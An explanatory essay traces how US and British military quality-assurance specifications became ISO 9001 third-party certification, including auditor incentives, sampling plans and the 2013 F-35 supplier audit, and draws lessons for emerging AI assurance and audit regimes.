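# What the spread of military quality assurance into civilian standards predicts for AI assurance

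## Quality systems, certificates and the bodies that issue them

A quality system is the set of documented procedures, responsibilities and records by which an organisation controls its work. Independent companies audit these systems against published standards and issue certificates to the organisations that pass. The best known standard is ISO 9001, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). More than a million organisations in 189 countries use it, according to *ISO 9001:2026*, a notice from the American standards body ANSI about the edition that replaced the 2015 text. Governments and AI companies are now setting up similar arrangements for artificial intelligence, with certificates, outside audits and official checks on the auditors. Much of this approach began as rules that armed forces wrote for their suppliers. What should people who rely on AI assurance expect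 if it follows a model that grew out of defence procurement?

The US Department of Defense wrote a quality specification, MIL-Q-9858, and revised it in 1963. NATO adopted its provisions as AQAP-1 in 1968, and the British Ministry of Defence took up AQAP-1 in 1970. The British Standards Institution (BSI) issued a commercial standard, BS 5750, in 1979. ISO built its 1987 ISO 9000 series, which includes ISO 9001, on these predecessors, as the National Research Council's *Elements of ISO 9000* (1998) recounts.

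### The part and the factory

A buyer can inspect a high-strength steel bolt for an aircraft undercarriage by measuring its diameter and thread, looking for cracks, and comparing its hardness with the figure on the drawing. Inspection and testing both examine the product itself, but ISO's *Conformity assessment* distinguishes them. Inspection is the regular checking of a product against specified criteria, while testing determines particular characteristics and usually happens in a laboratory.

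That is not enough for some properties. The only way to learn the exact load at which a bolt breaks is to break it, so the buyer pulls apart a few bolts from each batch and infers the strength of the rest. Other faults do not show on delivery. Steel this hard can absorb hydrogen while the factory plates it against rust, and the bolt may then pass every measurement and snap days later under load. The usual remedy is to bake the bolts soon after plating, but an inspector can rarely tell from a finished bolt whether the factory did so. The furnace record will show whether it did, if the factory kept one and filled it in honestly.

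An auditor of the quality system therefore goes to the factory and checks whether there is a written instruction for the baking, whether the operators have the current version, who may release a batch, when the hardness tester was last calibrated, and where rejected bolts go. The National Research Council's appendix reduces the ISO 9000 series to three principles: an organisation must document the processes that affect quality, it must keep records of important decisions and the data behind them, and once it does both, its products will go on improving. An auditor can check the first two, but the third is a forecast. The argument for it is that when a firm writes a process down, it often discovers steps that people carry out inconsistently, and making those steps consistent reduces variation in the output.

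A manufacturer's records can be better or worse than its bolts. A workshop with no paperwork may make excellent bolts for as long as its best machinist stays, while a factory with immaculate records can keep making bolts that are too thin because they were designed that way.

### Who checks, and who pays

The bolt maker can check its own work and declare that it meets the requirements, which is a first-party check. The aircraft manufacturer or a defence ministry can send its own people to the factory, which is second-party assessment. A body independent of both can examine the factory and put the result in writing, which is third-party certification. ISO uses the word "certification" only for the third kind. In *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017), the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), for many years the world association in this field, made the same point to firms that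 had "certified" themselves.

According to the National Research Council, the ISO 9000 series was originally used in contracts between two parties or for internal auditing. Third-party certification saves effort. If a bolt maker has forty customers who each send inspectors, one certificate that all forty accept can replace forty audits. But the bolt maker pays the certifier, whereas a second-party inspector works for the buyer, who suffers if the bolt breaks.

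ISO says it writes standards but does not issue certificates. Certifiers should follow one of its standards, ISO/IEC 17021-1. Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, formally check that certifiers are competent and impartial. These bodies have their own ISO standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Their international association was the IAF until it ceased operations on 1 January 2026, and is now the Global Accreditation Cooperation (Global ACI).

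Certifiers can operate without accreditation. ISO's *How to become a certification body* leaves the decision to them, and ISO tells firms that a certifier without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable. So a buyer who sees a supplier's certificate still has to find out whether anyone has checked the body that issued it. Even professional buyers confuse certification with accreditation. In a joint letter with ISO and the IAF, ILAC (2005), then the international association for laboratory accreditation, complained that customers kept asking accredited laboratories for ISO 9001 certificates "when they really meant accredited". The difference matters to a customer who sends bolts to a laboratory for breaking tests, because accreditation to the laboratory standard, ISO/IEC 17025, covers competence to perform the test, while an ISO 9001 certificate covers the laboratory's management.

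The bolt maker pays the certifier for the first audit and every later visit, and the certifier commonly pays fees to the accreditation body. The buyer, who relies on the certificate, pays them only through the price of bolts. Accredia (2020), Italy's accreditation body, cites the clause of ISO/IEC 17021-1 under which a certifier's paying clients are a potential threat to its impartiality. It singles out certifiers with few clients, or a single important one, because their income depends on keeping each client.

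ISO/IEC 17021-1 still lets firms pay their own certifiers, but it sets rules of conduct to protect the certifiers' impartiality. PAB's *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021), which the Philippine accreditation body uses to examine certifiers, lists these rules clause by clause. A certifier may not sell advice on management systems or carry out internal audits for the firms it certifies. Nobody who has advised a client may join that client's audit team for two years afterwards. The certifier must also examine its own sources of income and show that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality.

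### A certification audit from contract to renewal

The German certifier TÜV NORD's *Description of the certification process* (2025) sets out a procedure that follows the pattern accredited certifiers share. Suppose the bolt maker has signed the contract.

The first stage is mainly a document review. The auditor reads the firm's procedures, talks to staff, looks over the site and checks whether the firm already runs its own internal audits and management reviews. If the firm is not ready for the second stage, the process ends there.

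In the second stage the auditor checks whether people follow the procedures and whether the procedures work. The auditor and the firm agree the dates in advance, and the firm receives the audit plan before the visit. On site the auditor interviews employees, watches work in progress and samples records. At the bolt factory the auditor might pick a batch number, ask for its plating and furnace records, and then read the calibration label on the hardness tester. If the label is two months out of date, the auditor records a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. The auditor presents any nonconformities at a closing meeting with the firm's management, along with a recommendation on whether to certify.

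The firm then has six weeks from the last day of the audit to explain the cause and set out what it has done or will do. The auditor wants both a correction, which here means recalibrating the tester, and a corrective action, which means finding out why nobody noticed the date and changing the reminder system. If the firm does not close its nonconformities in time, TÜV NORD issues no certificate, or withdraws one the firm already holds. Otherwise the certifier reviews the audit team's file, decides, and issues a certificate valid for three years.

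During those years an auditor returns for a surveillance visit at least once per calendar year, the first time within twelve months of the certification decision. Before the certificate expires, auditors check every requirement of the standard again in a renewal audit. Between audits, the firm must tell the certifier about major changes. Short-notice or unannounced visits are possible, but TÜV NORD describes them as a response to events such as complaints, serious incidents or a suspended certificate. If a firm has many similar sites, auditors may visit only a sample of them. A firm can transfer a valid accredited certificate to a different certifier. When ISO revises the standard, firms have years to adapt. Certificates to the 2015 edition of ISO 9001 remain valid until 30 September 2029, according to *ISO 9001 revision*, a guide from DNV, another large certifier.

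Because the audit is cooperative, a firm that knows the date can tidy up beforehand. The auditor will probably notice a missing procedure or an expired label, but may well miss a furnace record that someone filled in without switching on the furnace. The results also stay mostly private. The audit report goes to the client, and the rules in PAB's checklist generally bar the certifier from sharing information about a client without the client's written consent. The buyer of the bolts therefore sees the certificate but not the finding about the hardness tester.

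What, then, does a certifier assert by issuing one? The fullest official answer is a joint statement, IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*. Customers should be able to expect that the certified organisation "consistently provides products that meet customer and applicable statutory and regulatory requirements". The two bodies then narrow this considerably. The standard sets requirements for the quality system and none for the product. A certificate does not guarantee that every product will conform, and it does not imply that the product is superior to anyone else's or that anyone has certified the product at all. PAB's checklist adds that the audit "is not a legal compliance audit". (The statement on ISO 9001 has since given way to a general one for all management systems, IAF's *Expected outcomes of management systems certification* (2019).)

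Most of the relevant requirements also come from outside the standard. ISO 9001 does not specify a breaking load for bolts, for example. The customer's contract or the law sets that figure, and the auditor checks that the firm has a reliable way of finding out what it is and meeting it. A maker of undercarriage bolts and a maker of bolts for garden furniture can therefore hold the same certificate. The promise about products is inferred from an examination of procedures. It could be true of most certified firms or of few, and only evidence about their products and results can show which.

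### What AI assurance examines

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the word "assurance" to accountancy and defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process, document, product or organisation. In AI assurance, someone gathers evidence about an AI system or its developer, judges it against stated requirements and reports the result. Under the guidance, an evaluation made without standards is advice rather than assurance.

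An assurer can examine the organisation that develops the AI, the trained model, or the deployed system, which includes the model and the software, safeguards and people around it. In the bolt example, these are the factory, the bolt and the aircraft. *Auditing large language models* (2023) proposed a similar division for the models behind chatbots, with governance audits of the provider, model audits before release and application audits of the products that others build on them.

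 <br>

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses slightly different levels. Its governance level includes board oversight and who may block a release, and its model level covers dangerous capabilities and the reliability of safeguards. Its system level covers the developer's own environment for the model: access controls, logging, incident response and protection against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up). An audit of finished applications would miss the system level, which applies before the public sees the model.

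Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. A company can follow an excellent release procedure and still release a model with a dangerous capability that its tests failed to elicit. A model that did well in testing can be used in a product that nobody monitors. Kim (2026) observes in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few existing resources for evaluating AI address both the process of building a system and the outcomes it produces.

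British practice already separates certifying how a company manages its AI work from testing the AI systems themselves. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a pilot in which UKAS accredits certifiers to audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. UKAS is developing that accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which also governs ISO 9001 certifiers, so this form of AI assurance inherits its rules directly from quality certification. The roadmap also describes a separate BSI service that tests algorithms, models and datasets to establish whether an AI system performs as intended. A customer told that an AI company is "certified" would therefore benefit from asking whether the assessment covered the company's management or its AI systems.

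Proposals for auditing frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are meant to join the two. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is the most detailed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes verification from evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power a training run used. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or the organisation behind it. An audit, as the paper defines it, includes both, and the auditors use non-public information.

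Model audits lack an equivalent of the drawing that an inspector checks a bolt against. *Auditing large language models* separates compliance audits, which compare a thing with a predefined standard, from risk audits, which ask open-ended questions about what could go wrong. It concludes that compliance audits alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance for language models, because the standards were still missing and because one model serves so many purposes. Officials at the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation interviewed experts on certification in fields from aerospace to medical devices. Their report, *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), found that certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature, after principles, standards and methods of assessment.

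Audit findings also go out of date at different speeds. Gomez and colleagues rate model-level audits as the most direct source of evidence on dangerous capabilities, but also as the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date, because new jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and new architectures overtake the results. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid longest, because committees and escalation rules change slowly. Gomez and colleagues also cite a 2024 estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, which would mean about ten during the three-year life of one management-system certificate. An auditor's findings about the company might still hold at the end of that period, but a test of the first model would be little evidence about the tenth. Certifiers and their clients therefore have a practical reason to favour audits of the organisation, which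 give the least direct evidence of how the model behaves.

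## The Pentagon's quality-program specification and what replaced it

### From every item to a sample

Before the Second World War, US government inspectors examined every item the armed forces bought and sent the defective ones back to the producer. In 1942 the Army published tables that let an inspector judge a whole lot from a sample. The sample size depended on the lot size, and the inspector accepted or rejected the lot based on the number of defects in the sample. *New DoD Quality Assurance Practices* (Richter and Lorber, 1994), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses for the Pentagon, reports that products improved and that the government needed far fewer inspectors.

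Each table started from an "acceptable quality level", the average rate of defects that the buyer would tolerate from a producer's process. Batches with a lower defect rate were supposed to pass, so that a competent producer would not have good work rejected because of an unlucky sample. The rules were stricter for serious defects and for producers with a poor record.

In the mid-1950s the Department of Defense handed inspection to its contractors, except for checks that the government reserved for itself. A contractor now drew the samples, dealt with the rejects and submitted the results with the goods. The government's confidence in a delivery therefore depended much more on how the contractor ran its plant.

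### MIL-Q-9858 and its lighter companion

In the early 1950s the Air Force issued MIL-Q-5923, a set of quality requirements for the major contractors that developed and built aircraft and missiles. These were complicated products, and according to Richter and Lorber, the Air Force had found that inspecting finished items did not give enough evidence of quality and that somebody had to control engineering and production at the prime contractors and their subcontractors. The other services wrote similar rules, and in the late 1950s the Office of the Secretary of Defense combined them in one specification, MIL-Q-9858, "Quality Program Requirements". The lasting version was the Department of Defense's *MIL-Q-9858A, Military Specification* (1963), which applied to any supplies or services whose contract cited it.

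*The Use of International Standards Organization ISO 9000 Quality Assurance Standards* (Beckerdite, 1992), a Navy officer's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, compares the clauses of MIL-Q-9858A with those of ISO 9001. Under MIL-Q-9858A, the contractor wrote its own procedures, but they had to cover the work from design through fabrication and testing to packaging, storage and installation. Workers needed written instructions for everything that affected quality. Inspection records had to give the number of observations and the number and type of deficiencies, and managers had to act on those records. The contractor also had to track quality costs and report its losses from scrap and rework to the government. Only the government could decide to accept goods that failed a requirement.

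A government representative could review the whole programme and disapprove it "whenever the contractor's procedures do not accomplish their objectives". This tested results, so a contractor with complete and up-to-date manuals could still fail if bad parts kept coming off the line. The government could put its acceptance in writing but did not have to, so the contractor did not necessarily have anything to show another buyer. The customer could also object at any time during the contract.

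Simpler products came under MIL-I-45208, "Inspection System Requirements", which the Army drafted in the late 1950s. It was meant for contractors who received a finished design with drawings and a list of the required inspections and tests. It would suit a firm making undercarriage bolts to an existing drawing, for example. MIL-Q-9858A was reserved for complex products that inspection and testing alone could not adequately control, so a firm still designing a missile would need to follow it.

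The heavier specification, MIL-Q-9858A, only ever applied to a minority of plants. Richter and Lorber cite a review of the plants where the Defense Contract Management Command, the department's contract-supervision arm, did quality work. About 800 met MIL-Q-9858A, 7,200 met MIL-I-45208, and nearly 8,000 worked only to a standard inspection clause. So only about one plant in twenty operated under the specification from which ISO 9001 descends. The civilian standard later offered much the same controls to firms of every kind.

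### What it cost, and whether it worked

Many senior managers in the defence industry thought the quality programme was an unnecessary overhead and wanted the department to use it sparingly. Richter and Lorber report that, in every independent survey on the subject, military contractors ranked Quality Program Requirements high among the things that drove up their costs.

Such complaints were common enough that the Pentagon set up a task force on military specifications as a whole, of which there were more than 40,000. The Defense Science Board's *Report of the Task Force on Specifications and Standards* (1977) began with examples of waste collected by earlier studies. In almost every one, the fault lay in how people had read or applied the specification, which usually allowed some flexibility that nobody had used. Officials picked the stricter options because they did not want to be responsible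 for a failure. Contractors complied with everything because they were competing for the work and did not want to look deficient. The task force found the most expensive specifications among those for general design, documentation and management, and MIL-Q-9858A was a management specification.

The panel's chairman was a senior vice president of Raytheon, a large defence contractor, and its members came from both industry and the services. The panel blamed both groups of users about equally, rather than the text, as might have been expected. If the panel was right, a shorter standard would have saved less than contractors hoped, because the same cautious people would have applied it.

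Richter and Lorber concede that the quality programme may not have been applied efficiently, but they add that "the resulting product performed as expected". They offer no failure rates to support this, and no comparison between equipment bought under the specification and equipment bought without it. Lorber was a former senior official of the Army Materiel Command and had helped to run the system he was judging. Aircraft and missile makers were also inspecting every item throughout manufacture, for safety reasons, while they ran their quality programmes. Even if the products did perform as expected, the inspections might have been the reason.

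### Three defects in eighty

The sampling tables had become a political embarrassment. Many plans accepted a lot with up to three defects in the sample, so to Congress and the public the government seemed willing to pay for defective goods.

Suppose an inspector draws 80 bolts from a large lot in which 1% are defective. The chance that all 80 are good is 0.99 to the 80th power, or about 45%. The chance of exactly one defect is about 36%, of two 14% and of three 4%. A rule that allows three defects therefore accepts this lot about 99% of the time. A rule that allows none accepts it about 45% of the time, so it would reject more than half of the producer's lots at this defect rate.

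However, the lenient rule is not very good at catching bad lots. The table adds a lot with 5% defective items and a third plan with a much smaller sample.

| Sampling plan | Accepts a lot with 1% defective | Accepts a lot with 5% defective |
|---|---|---|
| 80 items, up to three defects allowed | 99% | 43% |
| 80 items, no defects allowed | 45% | 2% |
| 17 items, no defects allowed | 84% | 42% |

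A zero-defect rule on 17 bolts gives the buyer about the same protection against the 5% lot as the old rule on 80, and it usually accepts the 1% lot. "Zero defects" therefore defines a level of quality only once someone fixes the sample size. With 80 bolts the rule is very strict, because a producer would have to get its defect rate down to about one in 8,000 to pass 99% of the time.

From 1986 the Pentagon issued a series of orders to remove acceptable quality levels from its specifications, and it allowed only sampling plans that accepted a lot if the sample had no defects. The services and industry first asked for alternative guidance but did not get enough of it. As a result, according to Richter and Lorber, contractors and government quality staff went back to inspecting everything. This was sensible given their incentives. A producer who checks every bolt can remove the bad ones before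 anyone draws a sample, and an official who insists on full inspection will not have to explain to a reporter why he accepted a lot with a known defect. But the department was now paying for a practice the Army had abandoned in 1942, and for the resulting scrap and rework.

Richter and Lorber wanted contractors to be able to reduce or stop inspection based on measurements of the process. Their original scheme used the capability index, Cpk, which is the distance from the process average to the nearer tolerance limit, divided by three standard deviations. If the hardness of a batch of bolts averages six standard deviations inside the limit, the index is 2. For the most critical characteristics, a contractor at 1.33 would inspect every item at first. At 1.66 it would move to zero-defect sampling, and at 2 in full production it could stop sampling. The draft standard that came out of the study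 took a different form, but it still let contractors ask the government to accept effective process controls in place of the prescribed sampling. A firm would qualify for less inspection by providing evidence about its output, which a certificate for its management system does not supply.

### The same controls, with fewer powers for the buyer

By the early 1990s, contractors who also sold to commercial customers faced two sets of quality requirements. Beckerdite compared them clause by clause and found no significant difference in what they covered. Two years later, Richter and Lorber reached nearly the same conclusion, except that they found ISO 9001 covered design control, which the military specification did not.

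The differences of emphasis come out best in a comparison that Beckerdite takes from a panel at an industry and government meeting on quality.

| ISO 9001 stronger | MIL-Q-9858A stronger |
|---|---|
| Design control | Calibration and measurement |
| Management commitment | Control of nonconforming supplies |
| Training and qualification of staff | Government review of the programme |
| Internal quality audits | Cost of quality |

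The panel thought both weak on continuous process improvement. That is awkward for the ISO 9000 series' forecast of continuing improvement.

Beckerdite prefers ISO 9001 and criticizes the military specification as an attempt to "inspect quality into the product", but that does not describe its text very well. He quotes a note from MIL-Q-9858A that calls it essential to control work operations and manufacturing processes as well as inspections and tests, and the Air Force had first taken this approach because end-of-line inspection was not enough. He may have been right about how officials used the specification, though, and the Defense Science Board made a similar complaint.

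The more important difference is that ISO 9001 left out four paragraphs of MIL-Q-9858A, which Beckerdite lists. They cover the costs of quality, the government's use of the contractor's inspection equipment, advanced measurement requirements, and government inspection at subcontractors' plants. He regards them as legal rights that have little to do with whether a quality programme is effective, and he thinks they belong in the contract. That is reasonable for a defence ministry with its own lawyers and inspectors. But these provisions helped the buyer find out whether the programme was working, and a commercial buyer who asks only for ISO 9001 does not get them.

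Simpler suppliers, however, faced more requirements after the change. Beckerdite found that ISO 9002, which was ISO 9001 without the design requirements, exceeded MIL-I-45208 in every area and could cost contractors more. Richter and Lorber also worried about the burden, since many of these firms were small.

Beckerdite also interviewed quality managers at 25 companies and concluded that adopting the ISO standards would benefit the department. All 25 companies had already registered under ISO 9001 or 9002, which he acknowledges heavily biased the answers in favour of the standards. The interviews are better evidence of why firms wanted certificates. Only one manager said that defence policy had played any part in the decision, and that part was minor. The other reasons were commercial, above all the fear of losing European customers after 1992.

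### The standard without the certificate

The Pentagon was slow to adopt the ISO standards. An assistant secretary of defense decided in 1989 to use them with military supplements, but none of the managers Beckerdite spoke to had heard of the decision. Richter and Lorber record that officials and many contractors at the time saw little benefit in changing. The department eventually switched because its budgets were shrinking after the Cold War and it wanted factories that could serve military and civilian customers on the same production lines, under one quality system.

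On 14 February 1994 John Deutch, the under secretary responsible for acquisition, authorised the ISO 9000 series and its American equivalent for new programmes, and for existing ones where appropriate. In June the Department of Defense told the services to use commercial standards generally and military specifications only as a last resort. The department's *MIL-Q-9858A (Amendment 3), Military Specification* (1995) withdrew the old specification from use in new designs and announced that it would be cancelled in October 1996. The notice also said that contractors who used the ISO or American standards did not need certification.

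The Defense Department, whose specification was an early ancestor of ISO 9000, adopted the civilian standard without endorsing or requiring third-party certification, as Richter and Lorber had recommended. They gave no reason, but the most likely one is that the department already had auditors. In *Changing Military Standards*, a 1995 trade-press account, Zuckerman told contractors to expect an audit from the department whether or not they held a certificate. A buyer with its own people in the plants would gain little from a second auditor whom the contractor chose and paid. Requiring certification would also have added fees to the burden on small suppliers.

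The question was not quite closed. Zuckerman describes a "tremendous internal debate" over whether the department's auditors should carry out ISO 9000 registration themselves. European officials objected that this would mix the customer's audits with independent ones and ruin the third-party system. A defence supply centre in Dayton, Ohio, nevertheless began a one-year trial in which it registered certain companies free of charge. The services did not agree among themselves either. The Navy proposed its own tailored version of the standard, while the Army had put nothing in writing. (Much later the department did turn to certificates, for contractors' cybersecurity, in the programme called CMMC.)

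Under this policy the department relied mainly on its own oversight for assurance. If that oversight weakened, the department would have no required certificate to rely on instead, and any contractor that held a certificate would have obtained it for other reasons.

### The F-35 audit

Contracts for the F-35 fighter required compliance with AS9100, the aerospace industry's extended version of ISO 9001. In 2012 the Department of Defense Inspector General sent teams to six contractors to check whether they complied, and published the results in *Quality Assurance Assessment of the F-35 Lightning II Program* (2013).

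Each team had 14 to 18 quality engineers, trained and certified in AS9100, with an average of 15 years of auditing experience. They compared practice on the factory floor with the standard, the contract and the company's own procedures. A finding was "major" if the failure was likely to make the quality system break down or reduce its ability to control processes and keep products compliant, and "minor" otherwise. The teams recorded 363 findings, many covering several problems, for a total of 719 problems.

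| Contractor assessed | Major | Minor | Suggested improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin (prime contractor) | 28 | 42 | 0 |
| Northrop Grumman (centre fuselage) | 23 | 42 | 1 |
| BAE Systems (aft fuselage) | 36 | 44 | 2 |
| L-3 (cockpit display) | 25 | 30 | 1 |
| Honeywell (oxygen system) | 18 | 20 | 0 |
| United Technologies (landing gear) | 17 | 34 | 0 |
| Total | 147 | 212 | 4 |

In nearly half the findings, people had not followed established procedures, or the procedures lacked enough detail to follow. At Honeywell, an inspector checked one component when the sampling plan required at least 20. If 5% of those components had been defective, a sample of 20 would have included at least one defect about 64% of the time, compared with 5% for a sample of one. At BAE, workers were supposed to discard a drill bit after 50 holes, but nobody was counting the holes. Lockheed Martin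 required its suppliers of critical assemblies to follow an industry standard for checking early production items, but did not follow it for parts made in its own plant.

Some findings concerned the aircraft directly. Lockheed Martin's laser measurements showed that airframes routinely missed the alignment requirements on the drawings, and the company sent them through final assembly without recording them as nonconforming. The team also found metal shavings in an engine air intake, where loose debris could damage the aircraft. Managers stopped the line twice during the visit to clean up, but the problems continued.

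In its reply to the audit, the F-35 programme office said that an accredited third party had certified Lockheed Martin to AS9100 and reviewed it periodically to maintain the certificate. The other five companies had to comply with AS9100, but a company can comply without holding a certificate, so we cannot treat the table as a score for six certified companies.

The government's own checks were also weak. At L-3 the team found no evidence that the local office of the contract agency, by then called the Defense Contract Management Agency, was doing any of the F-35 product surveillance delegated to it. At BAE the agency reviewed only about a tenth of the minor departures from requirements that it was supposed to review. The Inspector General recommended that the programme office set up an independent quality organisation with the power to enforce the standard. The programme office refused,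 saying that the agency already filled that role. The Inspector General replied that the agency was not accountable for the programme's quality goals, and separately noted that its "surveillance" of a supplier could mean no more than a brief walk through the plant every six months.

The 363 findings do not prove that certification fails. There were no uncertified plants making similar parts for comparison, and no count from before Lockheed Martin obtained its certificate. The Inspector General chose the six contractors because their products were critical and risky, so they do not represent the supply chain. A large team of specialists will also find more problems than a small one. Comparisons between sites are unreliable too, because some findings recorded at one company were about another company or the government. For example, 24 of the findings recorded during visits to subcontractors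 were against Lockheed Martin.

The audit does support the narrower conclusion that a company can hold a current certificate, keep up its periodic reviews, and still have many failures that auditors trained in the same standard class as major. A customer who treated Lockheed Martin's certificate as evidence that people at Fort Worth were following their procedures would have been badly misled. The audit was not designed to determine whether the plant would have been worse without the certificate.

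The measures closest to the product improved slowly. Quality action requests fell from an average of 972 per aircraft in the first production lot to 859 in the fourth, and scrap, rework and repair fell from 13.8% in the 2012 fiscal year to 13.1% in 2013. The audit also prompted many corrections. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported that 269 findings were closed by 24 September 2013, shortly before publication. In a later evaluation, the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the programme generally conformed to requirements and had improved, but still recorded 57 nonconformities with AS9100. The improvement followed an unusually thorough inspection on the customer's behalf, and the company was already certified when that inspection began.

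## How Britain turned defence supplier assessment into a certification trade

The Pentagon authorised ISO 9000 in 1994 but did not ask contractors for certificates. By then, the British Ministry of Defence would not place contracts without them, at least for work that needed formal quality assurance. Twenty years earlier, the ministry had assessed its suppliers itself.

### NATO's standard and the British versions

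NATO members bought equipment from one another's industries. If Britain ordered parts from a German factory, it could ask the German defence ministry to supervise the contract, which was much easier if both governments had the same requirements for the factory. AQAP-1, the most demanding of NATO's Allied Quality Assurance Publications, applied only where a contract cited it. According to NATO's summary of the third edition, it set requirements for a contractor's organisation, planning, documentation and procedures, and the contractor had to provide objective evidence that the goods conformed.

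Sources disagree about when Britain adopted AQAP-1. The National Research Council dates the NATO standard to 1968 and its British adoption to 1970. But the Ministry of Defence's *Standards in Defence News* (1987) states that the British versions, which were identical to NATO's, came into use for defence purchasing in 1973. It also states that NATO governments had worked with the AQAPs for the past 15 years. The Ministry had already printed the same text in a bulletin of March 1986, so that use probably began around 1970. Most likely, NATO issued AQAP-1 in 1968, its members began using the AQAPs with one another about two years later, and Britain turned them into national standards, the 05-20 series, in 1973. Defence Standard 05-21 was the British version of AQAP-1.

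From 1963, the Pentagon reviewed suppliers' whole quality programmes under MIL-Q-9858A. In 1968 Britain's Ministry of Technology, which then handled defence procurement, issued AvP 92, a specification covering a contractor's work from design to delivery. A rival account credits AvP 92 with setting the precedent for judging suppliers by how they managed quality as well as by what they made, but the Pentagon was already doing this. The same account says the Americans introduced their specification in place of the AQAPs, which actually came later. AvP 92 may well have prepared British contractors for the NATO standard, and the 05-20 series replaced it in 1973.

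### Moving the work to industry

The number of quality assurance staff at the Ministry of Defence fell from 16,150 in April 1968 to 13,780 in April 1972, according to figures that Lord Carrington, the defence secretary, gave Parliament (Hansard, 1972). Lord Orr-Ewing complained that spending on equipment had fallen by a third over four years and staff by only about half as much. Carrington agreed that there should be more cuts. Only about a fifth of the 13,100 staff in the quality directorates worked permanently at contractors' sites (Hansard, 1971).

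The ministry had an argument for the cuts besides the need to meet its budget. Derek Rayner, a Marks & Spencer executive who reviewed defence procurement for the government, thought it was pointless for officials to monitor subcontractors' production. In Orr-Ewing's summary, he wanted firms that produced inefficient equipment to lose future contracts instead. The Raby report, from about the same time, shared the principle that contractors must be responsible for the quality of what they supply.

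Sir Eric Mensforth's committee looked beyond defence to how buyers could verify the quality of engineering products and materials. In its response, recorded in Hansard (1971), the government separated mandatory checks, which protect safety and health, from voluntary ones. It also wanted public bodies to stop duplicating one another's inspections and those of private buyers. A certificate accepted by many buyers would solve this duplication. Rayner's penalty, however, works only if the buyer keeps track of which firms delivered bad equipment.

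By January 1981 the ministry had cut its quality assurance manpower by 50%. Geoffrey Pattie, a junior defence minister, announced the cut in Hansard (1981) and credited the policies that followed Raby and Rayner. He gave no starting figure and no evidence on whether equipment had improved or worsened. Pattie had chaired a study of how much more of the work could pass to industry, which he described in Hansard (1980). As a result, the average interval between assessments of a contractor would rise from two years to about three. The ministry would assess competent firms less often and weak firms more often, and would remove from its list any firm that stayed below the acceptable level. For important contracts, officials could still examine every part of a contractor's quality control in depth.

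This was still second-party assessment, and fairly sensible, because the amount of checking depended on how the firm had performed. But it was of limited use to suppliers with other customers. The ministry assessed only firms with a reasonable prospect of a direct contract, plus a few subcontractors whose supplies were critical. A bolt maker that sold to a main contractor, or wanted to reassure a civilian customer, usually had to find another examiner.

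### A market that buyers had not asked for

In 1976 an MP asked whether the government would set up quality testing for British manufactured goods based on the Ministry of Defence's procedures. John Fraser, a consumer protection minister, replied that many large purchasers were increasingly using similar procedures themselves, and that his department's enquiries had not found "any demand by purchasers for a nationally organised system of quality testing" (Hansard, 1976).

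Fraser's answer suggests that large buyers were content to do their own checking. It does not quite establish that nobody wanted certificates for quality systems, because the question was about testing goods. *Quality Management Systems (ISO 9000)*, a set of course notes from the University of Plymouth, describes how each customer audited its own suppliers. The suppliers had more reason to want a single audit, since they had to receive auditors from every customer.

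The British Standards Institution (BSI) had published a *Guide to the operation and evaluation of quality assurance systems* (1974), but it offered only advice. BS 5750 set requirements that a firm could pass or fail. Its first part, BSI (1979), ran to eight pages and applied where the buyer mainly specified the performance it wanted, or where there was no established design. According to its scope, only control of every phase of the supplier's work can ensure reliability in such cases, which was also the Pentagon's reason for MIL-Q-9858A. The second part covered production to an existing design, and the third covered final inspection and testing.

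The pressure to use the standard widely came from the government and BSI. In the late 1970s the Warner report on standards in the engineering industry called on the government to use standards more in purchasing and legislation and to rationalise quality assurance procedures (Hansard, 1980). In June 1982 Lord Cockfield, the trade secretary, promised that the government would rely more on independent certification in regulation and purchasing (Hansard, 1982). He wanted to make British industry more competitive internationally, whereas the Ministry of Defence had wanted reliable weapons with fewer inspectors.

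A White Paper followed in July. In *Standards, Quality and International Trade*, a minute to Margaret Thatcher, Cockfield warned that the White Paper would achieve the changes he wanted only if nobody doubted that the government was determined to use standards itself. In November the government and BSI signed an agreement, which Hansard's *Written Answers* (1982) prints in full. The government would pay BSI an annual grant and, where suitable British Standards existed, would try to use them in its purchasing instead of writing its own specifications. BSI would write standards fit for public contracts, "with especial emphasis on their suitability for certification and quality assurance procedures". Both would encourage public purchasers to comply with British Standards.

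BSI also sold certification, so it was agreeing to write standards that suited one of its own services. Sir Frederick Warner, who had recommended much of this in his report, signed the agreement as BSI's president.

The Ministry of Defence began to hand over its assessments in the same year, according to *Defence Body of Quality Knowledge* (Barlow, Bayley and colleagues, 2016), a guide by quality managers from the ministry and the defence industry. BSI's certification arm took over assessing stockists (merchants who hold and resell parts), and a national accreditation scheme took over assessing test laboratories.

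The lack of demand in 1976 was therefore a poor predictor of the later market's size. The same could be true of AI assurance, which the British government is also promoting as an industry. Demand that a government creates through its own purchasing may be weak evidence that buyers find the certificates informative.

### What public money bought

The Department of Trade and Industry launched a National Quality Campaign in April 1983, with booklets, videos and regional events. By March 1988 the campaign had reached an estimated 70,000 firms, according to Hansard (1988), and the register of assessed British companies had about 9,000 entries, 50% more than the previous edition. More than 5,000 firms had sought subsidised advice from quality consultants.

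The subsidies then grew quickly. These figures for the quality consultancy scheme come from Hansard (1991).

| Financial year | Spending | Completed projects | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–89 | £2.8 million | 903 | £3,101 |
| 1989–90 | £10.0 million | 3,263 | £3,065 |
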